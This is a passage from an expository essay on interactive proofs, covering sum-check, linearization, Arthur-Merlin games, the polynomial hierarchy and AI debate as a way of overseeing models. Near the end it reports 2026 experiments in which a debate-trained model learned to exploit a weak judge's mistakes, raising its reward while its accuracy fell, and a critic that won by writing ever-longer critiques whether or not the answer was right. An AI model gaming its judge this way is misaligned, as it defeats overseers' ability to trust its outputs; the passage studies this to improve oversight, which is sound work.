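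A prover could do somewhat better with other polynomials. The verifier knows only the formula's shape, so it has to allow polynomials of degree up to four for x and z, and up to three for y. A lie can therefore succeed with probability at most 11/101, about 11%. A field of 101 elements is convenient for working by hand but far too small for real use.

In each round, the prover must commit to a polynomial before it learns the verifier's random number. If it had known in advance that the verifier would draw 10, it could have sent a cubic that passed the check and also gave the correct value, 43, at 10. The verifier needs no secrets and can reveal each random number as soon as it has drawn it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which tests whether agents built on language models can produce proofs of this kind, also requires the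 agent to fix each polynomial before it learns the random point.

### Keeping the degrees low

The December 13 method couldn't reach PSPACE because each quantifier can double the polynomial's degree in every variable that is still free, a difficulty that is easy to miss in the example. F has degree one in x. "For all y" multiplies two copies of F, one with y = 0 and one with y = 1, so the result can have degree two in x. "Exists z" multiplies again, so the degree can reach four. Counting avoids this problem because adding polynomials doesn't raise their degree.

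*Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) gives the possible degree of the first polynomial as 3m × 2^n for a formula with n variables and m brackets of three terms each. With 100 variables, that is more than 10^30. Such a polynomial would be too large for the prover to send or the verifier to read, so even an honest prover would fail.

Shamir solved this by rewriting the formula. After each "for all", he renamed every variable already introduced and added "exists" quantifiers to set the new variables equal to the old ones. Babai explains that no variable is then used across more than two "for all" quantifiers, so the degrees remain small, while the length of the formula at most squares. Shamir also used plain sums for "exists", so a true formula could have any positive value up to about 2^(2^n), and his prover had to start by naming a prime that does not divide this value. The "or" used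 here keeps the value at 0 or 1, so any large enough prime works.

Shen's solution uses the fact that 0 and 1 equal their own squares, cubes and higher powers. If only the values at 0 and 1 matter, we can replace every power of a variable by the variable itself. This is linearization. For a polynomial P and the variable y, it gives

(1 − y) × (P at y = 0) + y × (P at y = 1).

Linearizing in a variable replaces the polynomial with the straight line through its values at 0 and 1. In the first ordering of the example, the polynomial after "exists z" has degree four in y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are x and 1, so linearizing gives (1 − y)x + y, or x + y − xy. This is the arithmetization of "x or y", as expected, because a suitable z exists exactly when x or y is true.

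The verifier doesn't have the polynomial, so it can't linearize it alone, and linearization takes a separate round. Suppose the prover claims that the linearized polynomial has the value 78 at x = 5 and y = 7. It sends g(y), which should be the polynomial from before linearization with x set to 5. The verifier checks that (1 − 7)g(0) + 7g(1) equals 78 modulo 101. For the correct polynomial, g(0) = 5 and g(1) = 1, which gives −23, or 78 modulo 101. The verifier then draws a new random value for y to replace the 7, and the next claim is about the original polynomial at that value. If the prover had claimed 79, it would have had to send a false g to pass the check, and the new random value would probably have exposed it.

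In the full protocol, each quantifier comes with a linearization of every variable that is free at that point. A formula with n variables needs n rounds for the quantifiers and 1 + 2 + … + n for the linearizations. The total grows polynomially with n and is 5,150 rounds for 100 variables. *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (2026) arranges the polynomials so that each one the prover sends has degree at most two, so each of its messages is three coefficients.

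### The total error

To bound the probability that a false claim survives, we add up the probabilities that it turns into a true one in each round. In a field with q elements, for a formula with n variables and m brackets of three terms, Katz counts:

| Type of round | Number of rounds | Maximum error in each |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | n | 1/q |
| Linearization of F itself | n | 3m/q |
| Any other linearization | n(n − 1)/2 | 2/q |

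The quantifier rounds have the smallest error because linearization has already made their polynomials linear. The total error is (3mn + n²)/q.

For 100 variables and 400 brackets, the numerator is 130,000. If q is a prime with 20 digits, a false claim has less than one chance in 75 trillion of being accepted. Each extra digit in q makes the error about ten times smaller and the verifier's arithmetic only slightly longer. The verifier can therefore control the error by choosing the field, whereas the judge of a debate can do nothing about Bob's mistakes.

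The bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power that knows the protocol perfectly.

Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check that the sum-check protocol, the core of the method, accepts true claims and rejects false ones with the stated probability. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) applies the theorem in a solver that proves its answers to a verifier interactively, with an error probability below 10^−10. The verifier runs several orders of magnitude faster than checkers of conventional proofs about quantified formulas.

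### What takes Bob's place

In the game, Bob has to find the branch where Alice's claim fails, and there may be only one. Suppose someone claims that the formula "x₁ and x₂ and … and x₂₀" is never true. It is true for exactly one of the 2^20 combinations of values, the one in which every variable is true. Each random try has about a one in a million chance of finding that combination.

The arithmetization of this formula is the product x₁x₂…x₂₀. Among the points made of 0s and 1s, it too is nonzero at only one. But over the whole field, it is nonzero wherever no variable is 0. With 101 field elements, that is about 82% of all points, and with 1,000,003 elements, it is 99.998%. In a large field, evaluating the product at a random point will therefore almost always show that it is not the zero polynomial.

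Meir, in *IP = PSPACE using Error-Correcting Codes*, relates this to the codes that protect data from damage in transmission. Such a code turns any two different messages, even ones that differ in a single symbol, into strings that differ in many places. Low-degree polynomials have a similar property, because two different ones cannot agree at many points. If the verifier had the encoded truth table of a formula, it could read one random entry and nearly always distinguish a formula that is never true from one that is true for a single assignment.

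Meir also notes that this explanation is not quite a proof, because the polynomial that arithmetization produces is usually not the code's encoding of the truth table. For example, "x and not x" is never true, but it becomes x(1 − x), which is nonzero at almost every field element. The polynomial xz(1 − z) from the false formula behaves the same way. So the verifier cannot just check whether the arithmetized formula is 0 at a random point. It needs the prover's intermediate polynomials to connect the values at 0 and 1, which decide the question, to the random point where it can do the calculation. Meir later proved the whole theorem using general error-correcting codes in place of polynomials, though the codes must support an operation like multiplication. This is good evidence that spreading errors is what matters, and that polynomials are one convenient way to do it.

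The verifier sets every variable, so it differs from a Bob who plays at random. When Alice and Bob play ∃x ∃z ∀y, Alice sets x and z, Bob sets y, and every value is 0 or 1. In the worked example, the verifier set all three variables, to 37, 58 and 10, including the two "exists" variables that Alice would have chosen in the game. The prover sent only polynomials and never chose a value for any variable. A winning strategy for the game would not be a valid answer in this protocol. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* explicitly rules out supplying only a strategy for the "exists" variables in its instructions for agents.

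The protocol would fail if the verifier drew its challenges only from 0 and 1. In the first round of the example, the prover's polynomial x was correct at 0 and wrong at 1. A verifier choosing between those two values would have lost track of the lie half the time, instead of once in 101. Over 20 rounds, a prover who can always keep one of the two values correct would escape detection almost every time, as Alice can against a Bob who flips coins in the midpoint game. Randomness helps only because the field has many more points than the two that have a logical meaning.

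Using those extra points requires the verifier to have the formula written out, because at the end it must turn the formula into arithmetic and compute F(37, 10, 58). It cannot do this for a function it can only query as a black box, as Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*. The judge in the formula game, by contrast, needs only the formula's value at 0s and 1s.

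The protocol also requires an honest prover to do a lot of computation. To find the correct polynomial in the first round, the prover has to combine the values of F over every setting of all the other variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of variables. The verifier only has to add, multiply and draw random numbers.

### Why IP goes no further than PSPACE

Shamir showed that everything in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The converse, that everything with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, is older and easier to prove. Babai notes that it follows from work by Christos Papadimitriou.

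The proof uses the same depth-first search as the proof for debates, but over all possible exchanges between the verifier and a prover. The machine computes the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. At the end of each exchange, it records 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. On the prover's turn, the machine takes the largest value among the possible continuations, since the best prover would choose that one. On the verifier's turn, it takes the average, weighted by how likely the verifier's coin flips are to produce each message.

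The answer is yes exactly when this highest probability is at least 2/3. The same search finds the prover's best message at every point, so no prover needs more than polynomial memory to play optimally.

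## What a single prover can show without the algebra

In Shamir's protocol, the verifier asks questions, flips coins and works with polynomials. Without coins, it can verify only claims in NP, which it could do without asking any questions. If it flips coins but doesn't use polynomials, it can handle PSPACE in a sense, but it has almost no chance of catching some false claims.

### A verifier that flips no coins

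Suppose the verifier may question the prover for polynomially many rounds but follows a fixed procedure, with each question depending only on the input and the answers so far. A prover that knows the procedure can predict every question. Without randomness, the definition of an interactive proof simplifies to requiring that some prover can get a true claim accepted and no prover can get a false one accepted. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* proves that such systems decide exactly the problems in NP.

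If a problem is in NP, the prover can send the witness and the verifier can check it. Conversely, any problem with a system of this kind is in NP, because a written record of an exchange that ends in acceptance serves as the witness. Anyone can check the record in polynomial time by running the verifier's procedure on it, computing the first question from the input, the second from the input and the first answer, and so on up to the verdict.

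- If the answer is yes, some prover convinces the verifier, and the record of that exchange passes the check.
- If the answer is no, no record can pass. If one did, a prover could simply read out its answers. The verifier would ask exactly the recorded questions and accept a false claim, which the definition rules out.

In the midpoint game, a prover can fool a verifier that follows a fixed rule for choosing which half to dispute. In the earlier example, Alice falsely claimed that eight steps of the halving and tripling rule lead from 7 to 20. Suppose a verifier takes Bob's place and always disputes the first half. Alice truthfully says that the fourth value is 17, the second is 11 and the first is 22. The verifier checks the step from 7 to 22, finds it correct and accepts. Another fixed rule might catch this lie, but unless NP = PSPACE, no such rule works for every problem in PSPACE.

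Irving and colleagues matched NP to a judge who checks one AI's answer and supporting argument. Letting the judge ask predictable follow-up questions adds nothing, because the AI could have included all the answers in its original argument.

A debate can reach PSPACE even though its judge flips no coins. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) describes a one-way interactive proof as a debate without the second debater. If the judge is deterministic, the remaining prover can prove only statements in NP, which have short witnesses. The record of a debate that Alice won is not a witness, because Bob may have played badly. A witness would have to include her reply to everything Bob could have said, which is about a million lines of play if he makes 20 moves of one bit each.

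Coin flips also prevent the record from being a witness, because a lying prover may have been lucky. The lying prover in the worked example with 101 field elements had about a 5% chance of being accepted, and the record of a lucky exchange would look flawless. Babai and Moran (1988) point out that it is difficult for third parties to accept the outcome because the verifier has to toss the coins itself.

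A verifier must risk some error to get beyond NP. If a verifier flips coins but never accepts a false claim, then a record of the coins and the exchange that ends in acceptance proves the claim, so the problem is in NP. Leshkowitz (2017), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, notes that a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the input length does not help either. That many coins can fall in only polynomially many ways, so a witness can list the prover's answers for all of them. The checker confirms that the prover answers identically whenever it has seen the same questions, and counts how often the verifier accepts.

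### Coin flips in place of Bob

If the verifier can flip as many coins as it has time for, but the formula stays as it is, the obvious protocol is the formula game with coin flips replacing Bob. The prover, Alice, sets the "exists" variables, and the coin flips set the "for all" variables.

If the formula is true, Alice has a strategy that wins against any sequence of moves by Bob, so she wins with probability 1.

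If the formula is false, Bob has a winning strategy. Against any deterministic strategy for Alice, Bob's winning strategy produces a particular sequence of values that defeats her. With k "for all" variables, the coins produce that sequence with probability 2^−k, so Alice wins with probability at most 1 − 2^−k. Choosing her moves at random cannot improve this, because it only averages over deterministic strategies that all have the same limit.

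The false formula from the earlier examples,

∃x ∃z ∀y : (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z),

has one "for all" variable, so the limit is 1/2. Alice can reach it by setting x = 1 and z = 1, which wins when the coin gives y = 0.

With more variables, the limit becomes nearly useless. The earlier false claim that "x₁ and x₂ and … and x₂₀" is never true can be written as the quantified formula "for all y₁ to y₂₀, not all of them are 1". Alice has no moves in this game. The coins refute her only if they set every variable to 1, which happens about once in a million plays, whereas a competent Bob does it every time.

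Repeating the game helps little. The verifier needs about 727,000 plays for an even chance of catching this lie, and about 10^30 if the formula has 100 variables instead of 20. Bob needs only one play, with 100 moves, to expose the lie in the larger formula. This formula is simple enough that the verifier could see the answer by reading it, but a complicated formula may also have just one refuting sequence, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it.

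### Games against nature

Papadimitriou studied this kind of game in *Games Against Nature* (1985). A player tries to win against an opponent, nature, that moves at random. The answer is yes if the player can win with probability at least 1/2, and no otherwise. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, summarizes his main result, which is that these games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Games against a random opponent therefore decide the same problems as games against an optimal one, provided that any difference in probability counts, however small.

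The corresponding problem about formulas is stochastic satisfiability. Each formula has "exists" variables and random variables, set in a fixed order, and the problem is to decide whether the player who sets the "exists" variables can make the formula true with probability at least 1/2. We find the highest probability by working backwards, taking the larger of the two values at each "exists" variable and the average at each random one. The problem is PSPACE-complete. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) gives a more general version, in which each random variable has its own probability of being true and the threshold can be any number from 0 to 1.

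One extra coin is enough to show that these games reach all of PSPACE. The game starts from an ordinary quantified formula, with coins choosing the "for all" values. Before play begins, one more coin is flipped. If it comes up heads, the game proceeds as usual, and if it comes up tails, Alice loses at once, which halves her chance of winning. If the formula is true, she wins with probability exactly 1/2. If it is false, her chance without the extra coin is at most 1 − 2^−k, and half of that is below 1/2. So the answer under Papadimitriou's rule is yes exactly when the formula is true. The argument needs no finite field or polynomial, only the fact that deciding quantified formulas is PSPACE-complete.

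In the other direction, the depth-first search from the proof that IP lies in PSPACE works here too, because it computes the player's best probability exactly and so can compare it with 1/2 however close the two are.

A verifier who only plays the game cannot do this. With the extra coin, Alice wins with probability 0.5 when the formula is true and about 0.4999995 in the 20-variable example. Telling these two probabilities apart by counting wins would take more than a trillion plays.

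Games against nature can describe planning under uncertainty. In one of Papadimitriou's PSPACE-complete problems, a traveller crosses a network whose links may fail before the next move, with probabilities that depend on where the traveller is. The problem is to decide whether some strategy reaches the destination with probability at least 1/2. Formulas for such games are still in use. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) uses a version that also has "for all" variables, so one formula can describe a game with two opposing players and chance.

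### The large gap

The gap is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim minus the highest probability that it accepts a false one. In the plain coin-flipping game with k "for all" variables, the gap can be as small as 2^−k, which is much too small for a convincing proof.

The gap between a verifier's probabilities of accepting true and false claims can be small at first. Leshkowitz's definition of an interactive proof requires only a gap of one divided by some polynomial in the input length. If a verifier accepts true claims with probability 0.51 and false ones with probability at most 0.50, tens of thousands of repetitions reliably separate the two cases. The number of repetitions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a polynomially small gap takes polynomial time and an exponentially small one takes exponential time.

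László Babai introduced Arthur-Merlin games in 1985. Merlin is an all-powerful prover, and Arthur is a verifier who can only flip coins and show Merlin the results. At the end, a deterministic polynomial-time referee reads everything and declares the winner. The rules require a gap in Merlin's chances under optimal play, so his probability of winning must be above 2/3 when the claim is true and below 1/3 when it is false. Babai and Moran describe these as games against nature with one crucial restriction, that Merlin's chances must stay well away from 1/2.

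The referee has the same job as the judge in the formal debate game. What differs is how the prover's opponent chooses its moves and how sharply the result must separate true claims from false ones:

| Prover's opponent | True claim wins | False claim wins | Class | Main idea of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier with fixed questions | Always | Never | NP | Write down the exchange |
| Second debater playing optimally | Always | Never | PSPACE | Halve the computation |
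| Coins, any difference counts | With probability at least 1/2 | With probability below 1/2 | PSPACE | Flip one extra coin |
| Coins, large gap required | With probability at least 2/3 | With probability at most 1/3 | PSPACE | Turn the formula into polynomials |

Babai and Moran wrote in 1988 that dropping the gap gives "substantially more powerful complexity classes". Theorists therefore already knew that a prover facing coin flips could reach PSPACE without a gap, but they expected that requiring one would rule out most of PSPACE. The results of December 1989 proved that the prover can still reach all of PSPACE when a gap is required.

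With arithmetization, Alice's moves are polynomials and the coins pick field elements, but this is still a game against nature. We can write Alice's coefficients as "exists" bits, the field elements as random bits and the verifier's final check as a formula. Feigenbaum states the result as a theorem about stochastic satisfiability. A polynomial-time translation turns every problem in PSPACE into formulas that the player can satisfy with certainty when the answer is yes and with only exponentially small probability when it is no. Even a rough estimate of the player's chances is therefore PSPACE-hard to compute, which the argument with one extra coin could not have shown.

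Suppose a false formula has 100 variables, 50 of them "for all", and 400 brackets of three terms each. If coin flips set the "for all" values directly, Alice may win with probability as high as 1 − 2^−50. With polynomials over a field whose size is a 20-digit number, her chance of winning is less than one in 75 trillion, as calculated earlier.

### Hiding the coins

In Babai's model, Arthur has to show Merlin his coin flips. The model in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), developed independently of Babai's, lets the verifier keep them secret, which seems to be a considerable advantage. *Interactive proofs* gives the example of Marla, who says she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste. Arthur secretly flips a coin to decide which drink goes in which cup, and she says which is which. If she is bluffing, she gets 50 trials in a row right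 with probability 2^−50. The test depends on hiding the coin, because if Marla could see it, she could answer correctly without tasting any difference.

The same idea works for graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one gives the other. A renumbering is a short witness that they are isomorphic, but there is no obvious short witness that they are not. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, renumbers its points at random and asks the prover which graph it started from. An all-powerful prover can always answer correctly if the graphs are not isomorphic, but if they are, the renumbered graph carries no information about the choice, so the prover is right half the time.

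This protocol has a large gap and uses no algebra, but depends entirely on the secret choice. Even so, a protocol with public coins can replace it. Suppose each graph has six points and no symmetries, so that it has 6! = 720 renumbered versions. Together, the two graphs have 1,440 versions if they are not isomorphic and only 720 if they are. The prover now has to show that the collection is large:

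1. The verifier openly draws a random hash function, a rule that assigns each graph one of 4,096 values, and a random target value.
2. The prover looks for a graph in the collection with the target value, and sends it with a renumbering that proves it belongs there.
3. The verifier checks both and records a success or a failure.

With 720 versions, the prover can succeed at most 18% of the time. With 1,440, it succeeds at least 28% of the time, so a few hundred rounds are enough to tell the cases apart.

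Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* that private-coin and public-coin systems decide the same problems. The general conversion from private to public coins adds only two messages and uses the same idea of proving that a collection is large. But it increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor, as Arnon and Rothblum (2021) point out in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*.

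Hiding the verifier's coin flips still matters for other purposes. Goldwasser and colleagues believed it was crucial for zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier of a claim and reveal nothing else. According to *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins*, even a constant number of hidden coins considerably enlarges the class of problems that a verifier with a fixed amount of memory can check.

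For a polynomial-time verifier, though, hiding the coins did not lead to PSPACE. In 1988, Babai and Moran reported that every natural problem known to have an Arthur-Merlin proof needed only two messages, one from Arthur and one from Merlin. Babai later described the December 1989 protocol for the permanent as the first that seemed to need more rounds for larger inputs.

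## Debates of only a few turns

Both routes to PSPACE need an exchange that gets longer as the question gets bigger. Debates in practice are usually limited in advance to a few turns. Under a fixed limit, the two routes no longer lead to the same class. As far as anyone knows, two opposed debaters can then settle more questions with each extra turn, while a single prover gains nothing from more than two messages.

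### One more turn, one more level

In the vacation debate, the winner depends on when the judge stops listening, because each new point about Bali changes who is ahead. Irving and colleagues let the debate run until one debater resigns because they can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind, though a fixed limit on length may end it sooner.

Two turns are enough if the judge can reliably rank any two destinations. Alice then has to open with the best one, because otherwise Bob names a better one and wins. The debate settles a claim of the form ∃x ∀y, namely that some destination x is at least as good as every destination y.

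The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how many alternating quantifiers they need in front of a polynomial-time test. Level zero is P. Level one has a single quantifier, which gives NP for "there exists" and co-NP for "for all". Level two has two quantifiers, which gives Σ₂ if "there exists" comes first and Π₂ if "for all" does. Each higher level adds one more quantifier. Each quantifier covers a whole message of polynomial length, not a single bit.

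Irving and colleagues match turns to levels in a table, which also pairs each level with a way of training AI. H is the judge and q is the question:

| Turns | What the debate settles | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂ | Two-round games |
| k | k alternating quantifiers | Σₖ | k-round games |
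| Polynomial in the length of q | Polynomially many quantifiers | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

The rows with a fixed number of turns are easier to prove than the last one. A problem in Σₖ is by definition a game of k turns, so there is no need to turn a computation into a game first. Working backwards from the last turn then shows, as before, that the player defending the correct answer can force a win.

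One two-turn question is whether a logical formula has a shorter equivalent. Take

(x and y) or (x and not y) or (not x and y),

which mentions variables six times. Is there an equivalent formula that mentions them only twice? Alice proposes "x or y". To refute her, Bob must find values for which the two formulas disagree, and there are none, so she wins.

The original formula has no equivalent with only one mention of a variable, because Bob can refute each of Alice's four candidates. If she says "x", he answers x = 0, y = 1, which makes the original true and her formula false. If she says "y", he answers x = 1, y = 0. If she says either "not x" or "not y", he sets both variables to 1.

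With 300 variables, a judge could not compare two formulas on all 2^300 combinations of values. But Bob names one combination, so the judge only has to evaluate both formulas on that one. Without Bob, Alice could propose a short formula that is wrong on a single combination, and the judge would probably never notice.

A third turn is useful when the judge cannot check Bob's objection directly. Irving and colleagues describe debate as a series of such steps, in which an answer can have a flaw, the flaw can have a flaw of its own, and so on.

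Longer messages can make up for fewer turns, but only to a point. The midpoint game needs 100 halvings for a computation of 2^100 steps. If Alice instead lists 1,023 snapshots at a time, she divides the run into 1,024 parts, Bob picks one, and ten rounds are enough. To finish in two rounds, she would have to list about 10^15 snapshots per round. For any fixed number of rounds, the lists eventually outgrow every polynomial. So when Irving and colleagues write that "short debates are powerful", they mean short compared with the tree of all possible arguments.

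### Why extra rounds do not help a single prover

Babai and Moran proved that Arthur-Merlin games with any fixed number of messages, two or more, decide the same problems as two-message games, in which Arthur sends his coin flips and Merlin answers. The class of problems these games decide is called AM. Letting Arthur hide his coins doesn't enlarge the class, because Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion to public coins adds only two messages.

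The proof swaps the order of neighbouring messages. Suppose Merlin first sends a 10-bit message, chosen from 1,024 possibilities, and Arthur then flips coins to test it. Suppose also that true claims always pass the test, and that if Merlin's claim is false, each possible message passes with probability at most 1/3.

Arthur can make the test stricter by flipping 20 separate sets of coins and requiring the message to pass with all of them. If the claim is false, a given message then passes with probability at most 1 in 3^20, or about one in 3.5 billion, and the probability that at least one of the 1,024 messages passes is below one in 3.4 million. Arthur can therefore flip his coins first and show them to Merlin, who will almost certainly find no message that supports a false claim.

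In a longer exchange, this swap puts two of Arthur's messages next to each other and two of Merlin's next to each other, so each pair merges into one message. Repeating the swap shrinks any exchange of fixed length to two messages.

Each swap also multiplies the length of the later messages by a factor that depends on the length of Merlin's message. The total is still polynomial after three swaps, but it may not be when the number of swaps grows with the input. In the sum-check method, for example, the prover could cheat if the verifier announced a single random point in advance. The verifier could safely announce four points, since a false cubic can be correct at only three, but the prover would then have to defend four claims, one at each point. That would grow to 16 claims after the next round and over a trillion after 20 rounds.

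AM lies inside the second level of the hierarchy. Another known result lets us assume that Merlin always has an acceptable answer when his claim is true. When the claim is false, he has none for most outcomes of the coins. So the claim is true exactly when every outcome has an acceptable answer, which puts the problem in Π₂. This is a two-turn debate in which Bob goes first and chooses the outcome of the coins. Two debaters with two turns can therefore settle everything a single prover can settle in any fixed number of rounds.

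By contrast, *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* proves that a verifier with a quantum computer needs to exchange only two quantum messages with one prover to decide any problem in PSPACE.

### A claim that needs one turn or many

A debate needs only one turn to settle the earlier claim that Facebook has no group of 300 users who are all friends with one another. Bob names a group and the judge checks it. Alice wins if any two members are not friends. The sum-check method, which uses a single prover, needs more rounds as the number of variables grows.

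Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved in 1987 that if a fixed number of rounds were enough for every problem in co-NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to level two. The argument combines the facts above:

1. Take any claim of the form ∃x ∀y. Merlin can name x, which leaves a "for all" claim, and then prove that claim with the supposed short protocol.
2. This adds one message at the start, so merging reduces the exchange to two messages again. Every problem in Σ₂ would then be in AM, and therefore in Π₂.
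3. So we could rewrite any ∃∀ claim as a ∀∃ claim and, by applying this to the opposite claim, any ∀∃ as an ∃∀.
4. A level-three claim ∃x ∀y ∃z would become ∃x ∃y′ ∀z′. The two "there exists" quantifiers merge, leaving a level-two claim. The same rewriting brings every higher level down to two.

Some problems in co-NP, such as graph non-isomorphism, have short single-prover protocols. If all of them did, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which most theorists think is unlikely.

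Someone who defends a three-turn debate by citing IP = PSPACE is therefore using a theorem whose protocol, in the version worked through earlier, takes 5,150 rounds for a formula with 100 variables. Single-prover protocols with only three messages stay inside AM. The debate theorem for PSPACE does not cover a three-turn debate either, because it also needs the number of turns to grow. But the argument from alternation still gives a weaker result for three turns, namely level three, on the same assumptions of optimal play and a judge who never errs. (If the judge can question the debaters privately, short games can do more, for other reasons.)

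### How many turns experiments use

Three experiments from 2026 show typical debate lengths. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared formats of one, two and three turns. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. In the one-turn format, Alice gives a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. The two-turn format adds a critique of up to 150 words by Bob, who is played by the same model as Alice, and the three-turn format adds Alice's reply. The order of moves in these formats matches the quantifier patterns ∃, ∃∀ and ∃∀∃.

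With one turn, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With two turns, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy on problems held out from training peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for one turn and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, adding a third turn compensated for this. Without a word limit on critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right.

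In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found no measurable benefit from turns after the first critique. In their format, one model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and both then make two rounds of speeches to a weaker judge. They compared this with a format that has no critic, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them.

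The programming problems suggest one reason why rebuttals added so little. A critic can name an input on which the program fails, just as Bob names values on which two formulas disagree. If the judge can check that input without help, a third turn is unnecessary.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing from a single AI advocate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

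These experiments don't test either theorem. The theorems concern what happens as questions grow within an infinite family, whereas each experiment used a fixed set of tasks. Nobody knows how close the debaters came to optimal play, and the judges made many mistakes. Neither the finding that rebuttals added nothing nor a useful third turn is therefore evidence about whether the hierarchy collapses.

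Two of the formats, those of Elasky et al. and Carro et al., also don't alternate. Both debaters speak at once in each round, seeing only what was said in earlier rounds. In the earlier game where one player wants x and y to differ, whoever moves second can force a win, but neither player can if both choose at the same time. Irving et al. allow for simultaneous turns by using Nash equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, but their table of levels describes players who take turns.

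### What nobody has proved

Mathematicians have proved that two-turn debates can settle everything a single prover can settle in a fixed number of rounds. They have not proved that debates can settle anything more, or that a third turn adds anything to a second. If the polynomial hierarchy is infinite, meaning that it does not collapse to any level, then both are true, and no fixed number of turns is enough for PSPACE.

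The standard assumption is that the hierarchy is infinite. Egidy (2026), in *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*, describes this as something researchers believe, and constructs two oracles, which are black-box functions that every machine may query. The hierarchy collapses with one oracle and is infinite with the other, so no argument that works equally well for every oracle can settle whether it is infinite.

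An infinite hierarchy would imply P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time judge could find the last debater's best move without help, which would make the last turn unnecessary. The same would then apply to each earlier turn, so for any fixed number of turns the judge would not need the debaters. The converse is not known to hold, since P and NP could differ while the hierarchy stops at level two.

In October 2026, two results from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values satisfies a formula with three terms in each bracket. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, which eventually falls below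 2^(cn) for every c above zero but is far from polynomial. Cook writes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) that 3-SAT "still takes more than polynomial time as far as anyone knows". The refutation does not change the comparison between debaters and provers, because the levels of the hierarchy depend only on what polynomial time can do.

The algorithm can also count the solutions of a formula, and by Toda's theorem counting is at least as hard as every problem in the hierarchy. This does not necessarily give faster algorithms for those problems, because translating a problem into a 3-SAT formula can add many variables. If the translation turns n variables into n², even the new algorithm takes longer, for large enough n, than trying all 2^n combinations of the original variables. Computational Complexity notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman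 problem for the same reason.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix using only additions and multiplications takes more than polynomially many operations. Anthropic's lower bound is about 2^((log n)^(4/3)). As Computational Complexity explains, ordinary computation may be much more powerful than this restricted kind, so the result separates none of the classes discussed here. It also doesn't affect the single-prover protocol for the permanent, because the prover does the hard computation there and the protocol doesn't limit the prover's power.

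Specialists disagree about how soon P versus NP will be resolved. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence in P ≠ NP had fallen from 97% to 95% after the October result and risen to 96% after the November one. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity on December 3 that he saw no good approach to the problem and did not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave open whether a third turn adds anything to a two-turn debate.

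## Two-debater protocols that also use randomness and algebra

Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in *Making Games Short* (1997) that two opposed debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE in a single round if the verifier questions them privately. Their proof uses the same kind of polynomials that a single prover uses. We therefore can't tell from the number of debaters which mechanism a protocol depends on. In some protocols, coin flips and polynomials only make a debate shorter or easier to check, while in others the second debater just supplies coin flips.

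### Refereed games

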